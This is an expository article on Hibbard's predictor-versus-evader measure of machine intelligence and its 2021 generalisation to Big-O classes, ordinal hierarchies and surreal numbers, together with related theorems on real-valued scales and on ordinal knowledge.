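*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) examines how many states are enough for a predictor to win nearly every round. The threshold is about 2^n in matching pennies and, by their theorem, about 10^n in a version with ten symbols. In matching pennies, a predictor with around 1.999^n states already wins almost all the time, so there is no sharp change at the threshold. It was still an open question how quickly the predictor's share of wins falls with fewer states.

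The elimination algorithm uses far more memory than these results require. For every machine in the level, it stores whether the machine is still on the list and what state it would be in. Ben-Porath's proof includes a method that needs less memory. It also tries candidate opponents one after another, but stores only the current candidate and that candidate's state. It doesn't need to store the history because both sides are deterministic, so the designer can work out beforehand what state the next candidate would be in when the current one fails. Adapted to Hibbard's machines, this method takes at most (2m)^(2m+1) states.

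| Level m | Machine tables to consider | Elimination algorithm, bits of memory | Ben-Porath's method, bits of memory | Lower limit, bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 406 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 46,656 | about 93,000 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 billion | about 26 billion | 37 | 4 |

The 37-bit figure is slightly misleading, because someone first has to build a table with up to 100 billion states. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it, and counts only the complexity of the strategy. Hibbard's finite-state measure likewise scores how the finished predictor plays, regardless of how much work went into designing it.

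### Computing the score

The finite-state score is computable, unlike the running-time score. If the predictor has s states and the evader has m, there are at most 4sm combinations of their states and last bits. Within that many rounds some combination must occur again, and from then on the game repeats. A program only has to check whether the predictor loses any round in the repeating part. For instance, when the predictor that repeats the last bit plays the reverser, the game repeats every four rounds, and the predictor loses two of them.

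The program can check every evader in level 1, then every evader in level 2, and so on until the predictor fails. It always stops, because no predictor with s states passes level 2s. The same games give the value of t.

The number of evaders makes higher levels impractical to check. A table for m states has 2m entries, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry specifies one of m states and one of two bits, so it can take 2m values, and there are (2m)^(2m) possible tables. A computer that checked a billion tables per second would finish level 5 in ten seconds, but level 7 would take about four months and level 8 nearly 600 years. Skipping tables that differ only in how they number their states would make level 8 up to 5,040 times faster. Even then, level 10 would take thousands of years, although a predictor with as few as 1,000 states could conceivably pass that level.

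It can be much easier to show that a predictor fails at a level, because a single evader that keeps winning is enough.

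## The 2021 generalisation to other measures of growth

Hibbard's running-time score depends on which list of functions it uses. Alexander and Hibbard therefore separated two ideas that the 2011 paper had combined: the general idea of scoring a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns may grow, and the specific choice of Liu's list of primitive recursive functions to measure that growth. They called this use of the list "somewhat arbitrary" and tried several replacements.

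### Replacing the list

A measure of growth gives every function a value. In Hibbard's version, the value is the position of the first limit that majorizes the function. With the list he suggested, an evader that takes 30k steps in round k gets the value 131, because level 131 is the first whose limit, 31k, is high enough. Level m then contains all evaders with a value of at most m, as before. The same method works with any other measure of growth: one sorts the evaders by the growth of their running times and finds how far up the scale a predictor can go before it fails.

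Whether this produces a single score depends on the values. The score has to be a natural upper bound of the set of levels that a predictor passes. With whole numbers, this is the largest member of the set, or infinity if there is none. Some other systems have no natural upper bound, so the result only classifies predictors by the levels they pass, without summing up those levels in one value. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) makes a similar point about properties in general. We may be able to compare things but not measure them, because some pairs have no order or because there is no natural unit.

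### Big-O and Big-Theta classes

Computer scientists usually describe growth with Big-O notation. A running time is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of n², where n is the number of moves so far. Both 5n² + 3n and n qualify. Big-Theta notation, Θ(n²), also requires the running time to stay above some positive multiple of n², which rules out n. A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is O(n²), and the Θ classes are defined the same way.

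For every computable function f, some predictor belongs to O(f). The predictor that simulates every opponent needs a single fixed running-time limit, but O(f) includes running times of 10f, 1,000f and so on. Alexander and Hibbard therefore set the limit to n·f(n) + 1, which eventually exceeds every constant multiple of f.

The O classes are nested, so a predictor in O(n³) is also in O(n²). The Θ classification agrees with the O classification for ordinary functions like these, even though no running time is both Θ(n²) and Θ(n³). An evader that needs only n² steps can idle until it has used n³ without changing its moves, so a predictor that learns every Θ(n³) evader also learns the faster ones.

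Big-O ignores constant factors, so levels 101 to 200 of Hibbard's suggested list, with limits from k to 100k, all fall into the class O(n). Otherwise it makes very fine distinctions, such as between n² and n² log n, but it doesn't give a single score. If a predictor passes n^c for every c below 2 but fails at n², infinitely many functions lie in between, such as n²/log n, and none of them is the natural cutoff.

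### Two scales of ordinals

Ordinals extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Any set of ordinals has a least upper bound, so a scale of ordinals gives a single score.

To measure growth with ordinals, one needs a function for each of them. Alexander and Hibbard use two standard constructions, the slow-growing and the fast-growing hierarchy:

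1. At 0, the slow function is 0 and the fast function is n + 1.
2. At each next ordinal, the slow function adds 1 to the previous function. The fast function applies the previous function n times, starting from n.
3. An ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, so one chooses a sequence that climbs towards it. For input n, one uses the function belonging to the nth member of the sequence, counting from 0.

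The sequence for ω is 0, 1, 2 and so on. For input 5, the slow function at ω has the same value as the slow function at 5, which is 5. The sequence for ω·2 is ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, so input 5 gives ω + 5 and the value 10. For ω², input 5 gives ω·5 and the value 25. In effect, the slow hierarchy replaces every ω with the input n.

| Ordinal | Slow-growing function | Fast-growing function |
|---|---|---|
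| 0 | 0 | n + 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2n |
| 2 | 2 | n·2^n |
| 3 | 3 | more than a tower of n twos |
| ω | n | outgrows every primitive recursive function |
| ω·2 | 2n | faster still |
| ω² | n² | faster still |
| ω^ω | n^n | faster still |

Both scales end at ε₀, the smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. A predictor passes an ordinal if it learns every evader whose running time is majorized by that ordinal's function. Its score is the least upper bound of the ordinals it passes, or infinity if it passes ε₀.

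The slow scale places the limit n² at ω² and the limit n³ at ω³, but the fast scale has no level between 2n and n·2^n. On the fast scale, a predictor that learned every evader within n² but not every evader within n³ would score 1, the same as one that learned every evader within n³ but not every evader within n·2^n.

The slow scale has gaps too. All ordinals below ω^ω correspond to polynomials, and ω^ω itself corresponds to n^n, so no level lies between 2^n and 1000^n, although big-O notation separates them.

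Repeating the opponent's last bit is better than always playing 0, and the slow scale reflects this at its low end. As on Hibbard's list, the copying predictor learns every evader that lacks the time to reach the end of the history, so it scores at least ω. The predictor that always plays 0 has a finite score, because an evader that always plays 1 needs only a few steps. On the fast scale, both predictors score 0.

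The fast scale extends much further than Hibbard's original. All of Liu's list fits below its level ω, so a predictor with an infinite score in the 2011 version gets at least ω here. Each computable function that can be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, to be defined for all inputs is majorized by some level below ε₀. The slow scale stops lower than Hibbard's original. Its function at ε₀ is 16 for input 2 and has about 3.6 trillion digits for input 3, but it is still primitive recursive and smaller than the fast function at level 4.

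Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, had already proposed a fast-growing hierarchy to fix Hibbard's infinite scores. He compared an intelligence measure to a ladder, which should ideally have a rung beyond the reach of any given agent, and called Hibbard's ladder too short. The fast scale is longer but still has a top. One can extend it past ε₀, but how to choose the sequences in step 3 becomes less and less clear, and unusual choices can change the functions drastically.

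A simpler way to get rid of infinite scores is to replace Liu's list with a list of all computable functions. The evader that runs a given predictor and plays the opposite bit has a computable running time, so it would belong to some finite level. Alexander and Hibbard mention such a list but leave it aside because they wanted examples with other number systems. No program can produce the list, and they conjecture that the resulting score would be even harder to compute than the original.

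### Hyperreal and surreal numbers

The remaining replacements are meant to distinguish all growth rates. If f(n) is greater than g(n) for all but finitely many n, f clearly grows faster. But if g(n) = n, while f(n) is n² for even n and 1 for odd n, neither function majorizes the other.

Alexander and Hibbard settle such cases by an imaginary election in which every whole number n votes for whichever function is larger at n. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) had used the same idea to compare agents, with environments as the voters. The election needs a rule for which sets of voters win. Either a set or its complement must win, adding voters to a winning set must not make it lose, and no single voter may decide everything. The voters that two winning sets have in common must also win. This is a strange requirement for an election, because it means that if the Dog party wins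 one year and the Cat party wins the next, the people who switched from Dog to Cat must be able to win the third election by themselves.

Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a free ultrafilter. They can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can construct one explicitly. In the example above, the even numbers win under some free ultrafilters and the odd numbers win under others, so the answer depends on which ultrafilter is chosen.

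Given an ultrafilter, each function corresponds to a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small numbers. They have no natural upper bounds, so they provide only a classification. Under the new definition of learning, a predictor learns an evader if the rounds it wins form a winning set, even if it loses infinitely many others. The predictor that copies the last bit, for example, wins every second round against the evader that reverses the predictor's last bit. Its opening move determines whether it wins the odd or the even rounds so, oddly, it counts as learning this evader with one opening but not with the other.

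To get a single score, Alexander and Hibbard embed the hyperreals in John Conway's surreal numbers. Conway's system has a standard way of choosing a number between any set of lower bounds and any set of upper bounds above them. The choice is 0 with no bounds, 1 with 0 as the only bound below and none above, and ½ between 0 and 1. A predictor's score is the number chosen with the levels it passes as lower bounds and no upper bounds. Many embeddings are possible and none is standard, so the score depends on another arbitrary choice.

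The table gives the advantages and drawbacks that Alexander and Hibbard list.

| Scale | Result | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's list (2011) | Single score | Fairly concrete; familiar numbers | One point more means little; all sufficiently strong predictors score infinity |
| Big-O and Big-Theta | Classification | Almost perfectly fine; computer scientists already use it | Not numerical |
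| Slow- and fast-growing hierarchies | Single score | Fairly concrete; differences in score are meaningful | Unfamiliar numbers; coarser than Big-O; all sufficiently strong predictors score infinity |
| Hyperreal numbers | Classification | Perfectly fine; numerical classes | Needs a free ultrafilter |
| Surreal numbers | Single score | Perfectly fine | Unfamiliar and difficult numbers; needs a free ultrafilter and an embedding |

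The claim that the surreal score is perfectly fine seems to be wrong. Without upper bounds, Conway's rule always gives the smallest ordinal above the lower bounds. The lower bounds 0 and ½ both give 1, so two predictors can get the same score even though one passes more levels.

### Why not use real numbers?

Alexander and Hibbard turned to these unusual systems because of a theorem about the real numbers. They proved that no scale F can give every function from whole numbers to whole numbers a real value while meeting two conditions: F(f) is greater than F(g) whenever f majorizes g, and the values have no upper limit.

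Since the values have no upper limit, there are functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on with F(f_n) greater than n. Let

g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + f_n(n) + 1.

From n = 5 onwards, this sum includes f₅(n) and at least 1 more, so g majorizes f₅. The same goes for every other function in the sequence. F(g) would then have to be greater than every whole number, and no real number is. (The published proof leaves out the final 1, but without it g could merely equal f₅ wherever the other functions are 0.)

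The theorem covers all functions, but the running times of evaders are computable, and a real-valued scale is possible for computable functions because there are only countably many. One such scale lists them as c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and gives f the sum of 2^(−i) over every c_i that f majorizes. If f majorizes g, f also majorizes everything that g does, as well as g itself, so f gets a higher value. These values never exceed 1. Adding f's value on Hibbard's scale, with the list of all computable functions in place of Liu's, removes the upper limit, and the total meets both conditions. The proof above doesn't apply to computable functions because its g may not be computable, even if each f_n is.

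The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a real-valued score for predictors. Such a score would be arbitrary, since it depends on the order of the list, and it could not keep the levels a fixed distance apart. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) gives the example of the running times n, n², n³ and so on, which all grow more slowly than 2^n. Their scores must keep rising but stay below the score of 2^n, so the gaps between neighbours eventually shrink towards zero. The slow-growing hierarchy avoids this by placing each n^k at the ordinal ω^k, below ω^ω.

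Alexander and Hibbard suggest that intelligence may have this structure. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander imagined an agent that forever designs new agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than their designer. If "significantly" means by at least one point, no real-valued score can represent the intelligence of all these agents. The argument is weaker if one only wants to rank the agents, because real numbers can do that if the gaps between successive scores shrink.

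### From a game to general intelligence

All these scales measure skill at one game rather than general intelligence. Alexander and Hibbard reply that any score for predictors can also serve as a score for a general AI. They assume an idealised AI that understands and obeys ordinary language. The AI is told to act as a predictor, after which it receives only the evader's bits. Its answers define a predictor, whose score becomes the AI's score. What the AI observed before the command can affect its strategy, so the same AI may score differently if the command comes at another time.

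They concede that this is only a proxy, because an AI could be brilliant at other things and poor at predicting sequences.

One of their reasons for preferring this game to chess was that it has no best player, because one can always improve a predictor p without losing any evader it already learns. This is true only if evaders don't react to their opponent. Let q be any predictor that plays differently from p after some sequence of evader moves. An evader that reacts can play that sequence and look at the reply. If the reply is p's, the evader plays whatever p will predict from then on, so p learns it. If the reply is q's, the evader plays the opposite of whatever q will predict, so q loses every round from then on. Any such q therefore fails to learn some evader that p learns.

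On Hibbard's list and the two ordinal scales, all predictors that score infinity tie for first place. Scales without a top, such as Big-O or a list of all computable functions, have no best predictor, because for any predictor, some level contains an evader that beats it, and another predictor learns every evader in that level. Sometimes one predictor scores higher than another merely because the levels leave out some of the evaders that the lower-scoring one learns.

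### The ordinals an agent knows

Alexander and Hibbard also connect the score with mathematical knowledge. A general AI might play by going through all the functions it knows to be computable for every input. It would assume that the evader's running time stays below each function in turn, moving on if the evader's behaviour proved otherwise. Its score would then depend on how fast the functions it knows grow. The most natural way to find very fast-growing functions is to use a hierarchy with very large ordinals, so the score should reflect the ordinals the AI knows.

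Alexander had already proposed measuring intelligence by those ordinals directly. In his system, a program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only programs of this system stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs stand for. For example, a program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it knows a program. Hibbard's score can be infinite, but no agent can know programs for all of these ordinals, so this score is always one of them.

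Alexander proved that if an agent creates another, knowing the new agent's code and that everything it believes is true, the creator scores higher. The creator can write a program that lists every program its creation knows to represent an ordinal, and this new program represents a larger ordinal than any of them. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, a chain of such creations must end. Alexander took this as a reason to doubt that AI systems could keep designing more intelligent successors, unless several of them collaborate and keep parts of the code secret from each other. The theorem is about mathematical knowledge, and he acknowledged that the descendants could still be faster and better at solving problems.

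Unlike this theorem, the link to Hibbard's game depends on a guess about how an AI would play. Alexander and Hibbard call the guess plausible but don't claim to prove it.

### Scoring a real system

The 2021 paper seems to have attracted little follow-up, and nobody seems to have published a score for a real AI system. Hibbard ran matches between lookup-table programs, but that was before he proposed the measure. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander asked whether theorems he had proved about his own method of comparing agents also hold for Hibbard's 2011 measure. Among other properties, he studied whether more intelligent members make a more intelligent team.

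The running-time scales would be of little use for comparing real machines, whose memory is finite, and only the finite-state measure can separate such machines properly. For every finite-state predictor, some evader wins every round by playing a fixed, eventually repeating sequence of bits. A Turing machine can play such a sequence by moving along the history once to find its place, which takes only a few steps more than n, however long the repeating part is. No predictor with finite memory can therefore score above 101 on Hibbard's suggested list, and repeating the opponent's last bit is enough to score 100. Finite-memory predictors score at most a few points above ω on the slow-growing scale, and they all score 0 on the fast-growing scale.
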